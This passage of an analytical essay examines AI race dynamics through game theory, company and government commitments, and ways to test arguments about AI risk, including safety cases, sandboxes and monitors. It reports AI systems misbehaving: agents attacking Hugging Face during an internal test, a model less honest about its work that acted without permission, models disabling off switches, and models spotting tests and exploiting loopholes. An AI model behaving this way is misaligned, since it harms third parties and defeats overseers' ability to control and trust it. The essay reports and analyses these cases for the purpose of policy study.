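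The assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two matters more than any of the payoffs. If each racer instead adds half the danger, so that the risk is p when both race and p/2 when only one does, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 1% and 10%. Above 12%, each developer does better by slowing down even if its rival races, so a developer strongly convinced of the risk would not need to trust its rival. Geoffrey Irving's view that companies could stop on their own makes more sense if each racer adds to the danger than if a single racer could cause the whole catastrophe.

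### Knowing that the other side is convinced

Even if Alder and Birch both put the risk at 10%, each may be unsure whether the other takes it seriously. Suppose each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other puts it below 6%. A developer with an estimate that low will race, so neither can be more than 50% confident that the other will slow down. Each needs to be 56% confident of that before it will slow down too, so both race, even though both are convinced of the risk and would rather slow down together.

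Private briefings for both companies would not solve this, because Alder has to know that Birch is convinced and that Birch knows the same about Alder. Otherwise Birch may race out of distrust. A public statement can create this common knowledge, because each signatory can see the other names and knows that the others can see theirs. Stronger conviction can also make up for some missing trust. At p = 20% each developer needs only 26%, so an even chance that the other is convinced could be enough.

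Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, make a similar point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They think that wrongly believing a rival doesn't share one's concern could damage cooperation, especially between countries with different languages and cultures. They also mention the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, whose many signatories publicly committed to avoiding an arms race. The leading companies are racing anyway, so common knowledge of a shared worry is not enough by itself to prevent a race.

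### Making it safer to slow down

Askell and colleagues use the same calculation as the game above, with letters in place of numbers. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, the probability each side gives to the other cooperating. The other four are changes to the payoffs, and each of them lowers the amount of trust the developers need. In the example, with p at 10%:

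| What changes | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 56% |
| Shared upside | Slowing together pays 6 instead of 4 | 45% |
| Shared downside | Racing together pays 3 instead of 5 | 43% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays 6 instead of 10 | 38% |
| Low exposure | Slowing alone pays 3 instead of 0 | 33% |

Developers would gain more by slowing down if customers paid more for safe products, and liability for accidents would reduce the advantage of racing. Askell and colleagues also suggest giving careful developers early access to the newest computing power, so that they would lose less by slowing down alone.

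A large enough penalty would make trust unnecessary. If the law took more than 6 points from any developer that raced, Alder would do best to slow down whatever Birch did, even if Alder thought the chance of catastrophe was zero. If regulators caught only half of the racers, the penalty would have to be more than 12 points. Someone still has to persuade legislators to pass such a law, and Congress has not passed one. A national law also can't bind a developer in another country.

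Companies can try to police themselves instead. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and shares good practice between them. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and punish companies. The White House accord of September 2026 has auditors but no legal penalties, so in this respect it looks more like the chemical scheme.

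The analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though Askell and colleagues admit that it may not. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If AI companies overestimate the value of being first, correcting that belief would help slow the race even if no one became more worried about catastrophe.

### A race in which everyone knows the danger

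*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which every team already knows how the risk of disaster depends on safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

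Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

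The formulas for the other cases are longer. With μ = 2, so that the strongest possible team's head start over the weakest is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions, they give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 67% |
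| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 67% |

In this table, more enmity and more teams make disaster more likely, although in some cases in the model extra teams reduce the risk. Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is the size of its lead divided by e, so it takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

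Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open, but this conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because the two papers are mostly about different information. Armstrong and colleagues show the danger of knowing how close a rival is, while Askell and colleagues want companies to show one another that they are following safety rules. A league table of model abilities could therefore make a race worse, while a reliable report that a rival has kept its precautions could make it safer. In practice, it may be hard to give outsiders such a report without also revealing what the rival's models can do. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

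The percentages are useless as forecasts because the model reduces AI development to a single race with one winner. But it shows that the chance of disaster can be high even when every team knows the danger. Each team gains by skimping on safety, even without underestimating the risk, and its rivals bear part of the added danger.

### A danger line that nobody can see

Experiments on climate change show what people do when they all know about a danger and have to cooperate to avoid it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in groups of ten for real money. They were not told that the game was about the climate.

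Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. An equal share of the 150 was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and said how many chips they would buy themselves, but they didn't have to buy that many.

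When players knew the line was at 150, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. In another version, they knew the line but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. But when the line could be anywhere between 100 and 200, nine groups out of ten bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the tenth reduced the chance of catastrophe only to 93%. Players in this version promised an average of 15.8 chips each, slightly more than the 14.7 promised by those who knew the line, but bought an average of only 7.7.

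Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the uncertainty about where the tipping point lay. The results for the least and most uncertain versions match the earlier results exactly, so those two are probably the same games, with three new versions in between.

| Where the line could be | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
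|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapses between the second and third rows, where the theory predicts it will. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the threshold for avoiding catastrophe is somewhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which saves the player €1.50 on average. In a range of 20 chips it saves only €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. Any range wider than the break-even point of 15.8 chips turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though every player believes in the catastrophe and wants to avoid it.

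AI developers also face an unknown threshold, because nobody can say how capable a system has to be before it could escape human control. A company can therefore tell itself that its next model probably won't reach that point. If the experiments are a good guide, finding out where the danger begins will do more for coordination than arguing about whether a catastrophe would kill millions of people or everyone.

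Vague warnings can still help somewhat. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that experiments have found people cooperate more when there is a threshold at an unknown point than when there is no threshold. A few large companies may also cooperate better than ten students who choose once and never deal with one another again. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is easier in repeated games, where each side can build trust early and retaliate later.

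Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that change countries' incentives instead of relying on fear. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members, so each country had a reason to join if it expected the others to. A rule like this can work even if scientists don't know where the danger begins, because the threshold is set by law and everyone knows what it is.

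### What the companies have promised

Some of the companies' commitments hold whatever their rivals do, while others take effect only if someone else acts too. Conditional promises make sense in an assurance game, but if every developer makes only conditional promises, none of them is obliged to act first.

In a 2018 commitment quoted by Askell and colleagues, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, so the promise gave its rivals little to rely on.

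Anthropic, which had been warning about catastrophic risk for years, used to pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version of the policy had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what the game predicts for a developer that believes in the danger but doesn't expect others to slow down, though we would expect the same from a company that didn't want to lose money.

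An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and Dario Amodei took up its phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

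Anthropic committed to the evaluators unconditionally, but every measure that would slow AI down across the industry depended on other companies or governments. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

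He had worked on the risks of AI since at least 2016, so belief in the danger can't explain why he called for a slowdown ten years later. He gave two recent reasons, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. His argument adds a condition missing from the game, that slowing down helps only if the developers have something useful to do with the time.

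Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei within hours, creating common knowledge that private talks between them could not. Altman said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Musk first replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from public release. Holding back releases would not address the danger Amodei had just described, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

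All three men also had reasons to keep going. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster, and Anthropic and OpenAI had share sales to consider. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down and keeps their places, so a rival has reason to discount its call for a slowdown. The evaluators are a better sign of good faith because they burden Anthropic even if nobody follows its example.

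In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that the evaluators had started work and proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the one unconditional step has been hindered by the difficulty of giving outsiders enough information to verify safety without revealing how far ahead a company is.

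| Commitment | Does it depend on others? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No, though OpenAI followed Anthropic | Under way, reportedly with limited access |
| Anthropic would stop if it decided that AI could not be built safely | Only on its own judgement | Anthropic believes that it can be |
| Shared limits on the pace of AI in democratic countries | Yes | A proposal |
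| Coordination between the US and China | Yes | An incident hotline and talks |

TheZvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would, he is in an assurance game and mainly lacks confidence that others would pause too. If he would not, he thinks the benefits of continuing are worth the risk, so better verification alone would never get him to agree to a pause.

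Amodei hopes to change his rivals' behaviour in a different way, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. In the game, this reduces what a company loses by being careful alone. His evidence is his own account of recruitment, and TheZvi suspects that some candidates tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else.

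### The United States and China

Governments find it even harder to trust each other than companies do, because no court can enforce a promise between them. In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay.

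A hotline can make an incident common knowledge between the two governments. It could also help them work out where the danger begins, if both report honestly. But it doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's data centres. In terms of the game, the two sides have started to exchange information about p but still have little basis for estimating q.

Public opinion puts less pressure to cooperate on the American and Chinese governments than on most others. In a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their countries' positions in the AI competition.

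### When the argument makes states race

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe usually start from the claim that AI will be extremely powerful. A government may accept that claim and conclude that it has to build such AI before its rivals do. In a letter he signed in 1939, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany was interested. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the work that followed grew into the Manhattan Project, although Germany never came close to building a bomb.

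A briefing could leave Ruth Dalby, the invented senator, more worried about AI but less willing to slow it down. Suppose it convinces her that racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that the first country with superintelligence would dominate the rest. The second belief raises the payoff for racing alone from 10 points to 40 and means a country left behind loses 30. A 10% risk made this an assurance game under the original payoffs, but under the new ones it is a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 36%. Even at 40%, she would want the US to slow down only if she was about 90% sure that China would too.

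A reader could take from Amodei's own warnings either that AI is too dangerous to rush or that America must not lose the race to build it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he calls China the country most likely to overtake the US in AI and says that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both answered the September warnings by pointing to the race with China. But they may have seen AI as a race long before anyone warned them about extinction, so their replies don't show that the warnings led them to see it that way.

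Whether a warning has this effect probably depends on which danger it describes. A warning that a rival will use AI as a weapon makes building it first look like a defence. But if the danger is that nobody will be able to control AI, the winner of the race may get no prize, and Dalby has no reason to raise the value of the prize from 10 points to 40. An advocate who wants governments to slow down should therefore spend more time on why control might fail than on how much power AI would bring. This advice follows from the payoffs, and evidence from briefings or experiments would be needed to know whether real officials respond the same way.

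Export controls on chips have a similar double effect. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a lead of 0.5 takes full precautions if enmity is 0.5, but only half as many if enmity rises to 1. By keeping advanced chips from China, the US may gain enough of a lead to be more cautious, as Amodei hopes. If the controls also convince each government that the other's success would be a disaster, the added enmity could cancel the entire benefit.

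## How could a more convincing case be built and tested?

A case for AI risk can become more convincing because the evidence improves and people understand it better, or because someone presents it more effectively. Better presentation would help a false claim just as much, so the methods below focus on evidence and understanding. Using them honestly means accepting that they may weaken the case. For example, if careful work showed that ordinary training reliably removes power-seeking, an honest advocate would publicise the result and lower their estimate of the risk.

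### Premises, numbers and cruxes

The easiest improvement is for advocates to write down each premise, how probable they think it is, and what would change their minds. Critics can then see which premise they disagree with. Suppose an advocate puts the chance that developers release a power-seeking system at 50%, and the chance that people then fail to stop it at 40%, for a total of 20%. A sceptic says 40% and 1%, for a total of 0.4%. Their totals differ by a factor of 50, mainly because they disagree about the second premise. They would do better to discuss whether people could stop such a system than to look at another example of a misbehaving model.

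A numerical estimate still needs evidence behind it, and who makes the estimate also matters. In *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts asked AI risk researchers which evidence they found most convincing. Everyone interviewed was already concerned about the risk and spent working time on reducing it. AI Impacts warns that the interviewees therefore have an incentive to interpret the evidence as stronger than it is, and that the interviews are not an unbiased review. It would help to ask equally well-informed sceptics the same questions.

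### Predictions with dates

People who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk can say in advance which results would count against their case. Those results would have to come before extinction, since nobody could use extinction itself as a test. Naming them in advance would address Marc Andreessen's complaint that the case can't be tested.

Suppose advocates say that, if alignment is as hard as they think, there is a 60% chance that an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers without anyone telling it to by the end of 2028. Sceptics say that if alignment is easier, the chance is 10%. A listener who starts out giving the advocates' view a 20% chance should raise that to 60% if the event happens and lower it to 10% if it doesn't. If it doesn't happen, an advocate who has published this prediction can't easily claim in 2029 that its absence is no evidence against their view.

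Predictions only help if the two sides disagree about them. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, worried experts and sceptical superforecasters often expected the same things in the near term. Early events are also weak evidence for or against the later premises, such as the claim that a loss of control would be permanent.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If companies respond by improving their security and no agent escapes, the advocates will look wrong even if they were right about the danger. They could avoid this by predicting what models will try to do inside a sealed test, where better company security doesn't change what the models attempt.

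People can also make many predictions and advertise only the successes. Someone who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true by luck, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right. The whole list therefore has to be public from the start, with a named judge for each prediction.

### Demonstrations and incidents

How worrying an AI system's misbehavior is depends partly on whether somebody prompted it. If researchers tell a model to reach a goal no matter what and it disables its off switch, they have shown that it can do so. It would be more worrying if the model did this without being asked.

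Incidents in ordinary use avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access. This is evidence that alignment is difficult and that tests miss failures. But OpenAI also noticed the failures, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access, so a sceptic who expects people to correct mistakes can fairly cite the same incident.

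How often the behaviour occurs matters as much as whether it occurs at all. One alarming transcript could be the only one in a million attempts. And if a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of tests). At that rate, a company running a million tasks a day would have 3,000 failures a day.

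Running the same tests on successive models gives some idea of whether alignment is improving or getting worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by TheZvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. A newer model can therefore behave worse than the one before it, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

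It is hardest to establish whether a behaviour generalises to other models and situations. A fault that comes from one badly designed training task may disappear when the developer fixes the task. Good behaviour may also fail to generalise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

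The attack on Hugging Face is fairly strong evidence on the first of these questions, because nobody asked the agents to attack a real company. It is weaker evidence on the other two, because it was one attack by one developer's agents. A public register that recorded both incidents and the number of runs without one would let outsiders judge how typical such an attack is.

### A standing panel

Legislators can't check all this evidence themselves, and the people who brief them usually have a side. A standing panel could assess the evidence for all of them. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 agreed to support one. Its first publication was the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed. They often declined to give confident views because scientists were still working towards a consensus. The first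 full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), again warned that much of the research was not yet settled.

Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and Geoffrey Hinton was an adviser. The senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions were slanted. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. A sceptic might expect a report chaired by Bengio to be biased, but a finding that survives review by all these people deserves more weight than the same finding in a campaigner's briefing.

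The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988. Like the AI panel, it summarises existing research and avoids recommending particular policies. But governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line. This process is slow and can lead to cautious wording, but it makes the findings awkward for governments to reject later. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the AI panel's drafts, but the writers have the final say. This makes the AI report faster to produce and more independent, but also easier for governments to ignore. The countries that nominated advisers for 2026 include China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

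Climate scientists also have a century and a half of temperature measurements, while the AI panel has to assess systems that change within months and dangers that may come from systems nobody has built. The panel's 2026 report came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a legislator who relied on it in September would have missed the most important incident of the year. It would help if the panel published short updates after major incidents.

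Even a perfect panel might not lead to action. The IPCC has become steadily more confident that people are warming the planet, yet global emissions rose for most of that time.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

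Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes the US government making both mistakes within about seven months. The writer, who used to work in the White House and notes that his views are not OpenAI's, recalls that a leaked draft order dismissed catastrophic AI risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". By June 2026, he says, the administration was in effect deciding which advanced models companies could release, but nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He thinks the danger is real and that the government had no standard ready because officials had ignored the danger for so long.

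Karnofsky (2024) suggests in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies adopt rough safety commitments now, because research could take decades to mature. They would then look for problems and keep revising the commitments, much as they do with their products. He asks critics to worry less about whether the first version is rigorous and more about how often companies revise it and whether they settle the questions they left open.

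This is better than waiting, but a company that can revise its commitments can also weaken them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Governments could let companies revise their methods freely but require an outside body's approval for any change that lowers the standard.

### Safety cases

People who warn about AI have done most of the arguing so far. In a safety case, the developer must instead argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases before, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

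A developer might claim that its agents will not harm anyone outside the company during training. It could support this by arguing that the model has no tendency to attack other systems, that its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) would hold if the model tried, and that monitors would catch an escape in time. A critic can then ask for the evidence behind each of these claims.

OpenAI proposed something like this on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level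 of capability brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of what OpenAI wants developers to do:

- avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks
- track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and stop if they do so too often
- attack their own sandboxes to find the gaps
- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards
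- monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically before it does harm

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

TheZvi thinks the September guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but that they would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of dangers, since a list covers only what somebody has thought of. He would also count an attempted attack as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when a company deploys the model.

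OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing harm. A good safety case has to show that these layers don't share a weakness. If alignment, the sandbox and the monitors each fail 10% of the time, and do so independently, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. But if there is a 5% chance that the model is clever enough to get past all of them, the chance of total failure is just over 5%. Adding a fourth layer that the same model could defeat would hardly reduce it.

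Someone also has to check the case. OpenAI chose four outside organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, according to TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not tried it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

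These are good claims to test, because a clear counterexample would refute any of the first three. But Apollo's access is limited. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

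It is also unclear when a developer should have to present a new case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes a later proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

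The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh raised similar problems two years earlier in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024). She objected that companies set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification and that nothing held developers accountable for wrongly rating a dangerous system as safe. She also pointed out that several models together might cause a catastrophe, which testing one model at a time could miss. The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents makes that last objection more plausible.

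For now, developers mostly judge their own evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI deserves credit for waiting, but it also decided how much evidence would be enough.

Safety cases could still be the most useful of these methods for legislators. Ruth Dalby, the invented senator, doesn't have to believe a forecast of extinction to ask a company why its system is safe. She would learn from a poor answer that the company can't justify calling its system safe, which she couldn't learn from a survey of experts.

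### Do facts change minds?

All of this assumes that people respond to better evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides some of the best recent support for that assumption. The participants were American adults, recruited online, who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landings were faked. Each person described the theory and why they believed it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI model.

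The first experiment had 1,290 participants across all versions. In the standard version, the model tried to change people's minds with evidence. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

| Instructions to the AI model | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Persuade, using evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Persuade, but as briefly as possible | 13.8 |
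| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Withholding the facts removed most of the effect. Removing the instruction to persuade made no detectable difference, but the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about six or seven points. The version without facts also lacked sources and reasoned rebuttals, so we can't tell whether the facts, the sources or the rebuttals mattered most.

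In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points among those who discussed their theory with the model, compared with 1.4 points in a group who chatted with it about something else, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation. Belief fell about as much among people who had already heard many counterarguments as among anyone else.

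This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform people rather than manipulate them, but it may not carry over to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Many conspiracy theories are about past events that left records. If someone thinks the flag on the moon was waving in the wind, the model can explain that a rod along the top edge held it out. No comparable fact shows whether a superintelligence will seek power in 2040. Disputes about existential risk are mostly about causes and forecasts like this one, and long debate barely moved the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration.

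The participants also started with an average confidence of about 80, and the conversations made them less sure. Getting someone to doubt a strong belief may be easier than getting them to adopt a frightening new one. If an AI model discussed AI risk, some listeners would also think its developer had trained it to be reassuring, while others might think its warnings were marketing.

Tailoring is probably the easiest part to transfer. A model could ask a sceptic for their reasons and respond to those, including with facts that favour the sceptic. Researchers could run the same experiment on beliefs about AI, with a second model arguing against worrying, and test whether both models change people's beliefs equally.

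### A trial with legislators

No published trial has tested whether briefings on AI risk change what legislators do. A campaign group could run one by randomly giving half of a group of legislators a briefing on AI risk and the other half a briefing of the same length on another aspect of AI. Both halves need a briefing because a politician might start asking questions simply after spending 45 minutes on AI. The campaign group could then compare the two halves for a year, using public records of who asked questions about AI, sponsored bills and voted for them.

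The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose a third of parliamentarians sign a statement after the usual briefing, as ControlAI found at first, and a new version raises this to 43%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 33% and 43%. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The trial would need about 370 participants in each group, or 740 altogether, which is more than the 650 members of the House of Commons. Other comparisons would need very different sample sizes.

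| Comparison | Rates | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Brief willing legislators now or in six months | 33% sign or 7% sign | about 34 |
| New briefing or usual one | 43% sign or 33% sign | about 370 |
| Briefing doubles support for an amendment | 4% or 2% | about 1,140 |
| Briefing adds ten points, but only a third attend | 36.3% or 33% | about 3,200 |

The test in the first row is the most practical. ControlAI gave 140 introductory briefings in a year and a half, so it could have randomized their order and compared signatures between those already briefed and those still waiting, without denying anyone a briefing. The 7% is a guess based on the share of all MPs who had signed by May 2026. Such a trial would show whether briefings produce signatures among people willing to attend, but not which argument persuaded them or whether anyone would vote differently.

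Votes are much harder to study. British MPs usually vote with their party, so it is hard to infer an MP's beliefs from a vote. Few MPs sponsor amendments on AI, and only 11 backed the "kill switch" proposal in March 2026. If a briefed MP persuades an unbriefed one, the briefed and unbriefed groups also become more alike, and the briefing looks less effective than it was.

Including staff would increase the sample, but people in the same office share information, so the researchers would have to assign whole offices rather than individuals. A better option is to use many separate legislatures. American state legislatures have more than 7,000 members, and legislators in one state are unlikely to spend much time persuading those in another. The Brazilian study of reminder letters had a similar advantage, because it covered more than 2,000 municipalities.

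A trial of this kind should also measure understanding. Researchers could give some legislators a version with a deliberately weak argument, then ask all the legislators for the best objection to what they heard. If the weak version is just as persuasive, the briefing is persuading people for reasons other than the strength of its argument.

### Persuading people honestly

Exaggerating the risk, even a little, makes it harder for anyone to find out if advocates are wrong about it. Some advocates may feel that exaggeration is justified if everyone's life is at stake, but that assumes they are right about the risk. Someone who thinks losing to China is the greater danger could exaggerate for equally sincere reasons.

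Being open about uncertainty also protects advocates' credibility later. If the chance of catastrophe by 2036 is 10%, there is a 90% chance that none will have happened by then. In that case, legislators who heard "AI is going to kill us" would have reason to feel misled, unlike those who heard that the chance was 10%.

True statements alone can also mislead people. A briefer who shows a video of a model deceiving its users should say whether researchers prompted the deception and how often the model behaved well. The experiments by Costello and colleagues varied whether an AI model offered evidence, but not whether the evidence was true. Because they don't show that true claims persuade people better than confident, detailed falsehoods, advocates have to make sure their own claims are accurate.

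Admitting an intention to persuade may make an argument only slightly less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told participants in advance that the AI model would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Campaigners can therefore probably say who funds them and what law they want without losing much of their audience.

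False alarms are harder to judge. A precaution with small downsides can be worth taking against an unlikely disaster, so even a good policy would produce many false alarms. But people stop listening after repeated false alarms. If a tenth of the remaining audience stops listening after each one, only about 35% are left after ten. Some of the harm also falls on people who had no say, such as patients who have to wait longer for a treatment.

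A briefer could tell Dalby that they put the risk at 10% and that many well-informed people put it below 1%. The briefer could also say which results over the next two years would make them lower their own estimate. Dalby might be less alarmed afterwards, but she would know what to ask at the next meeting.
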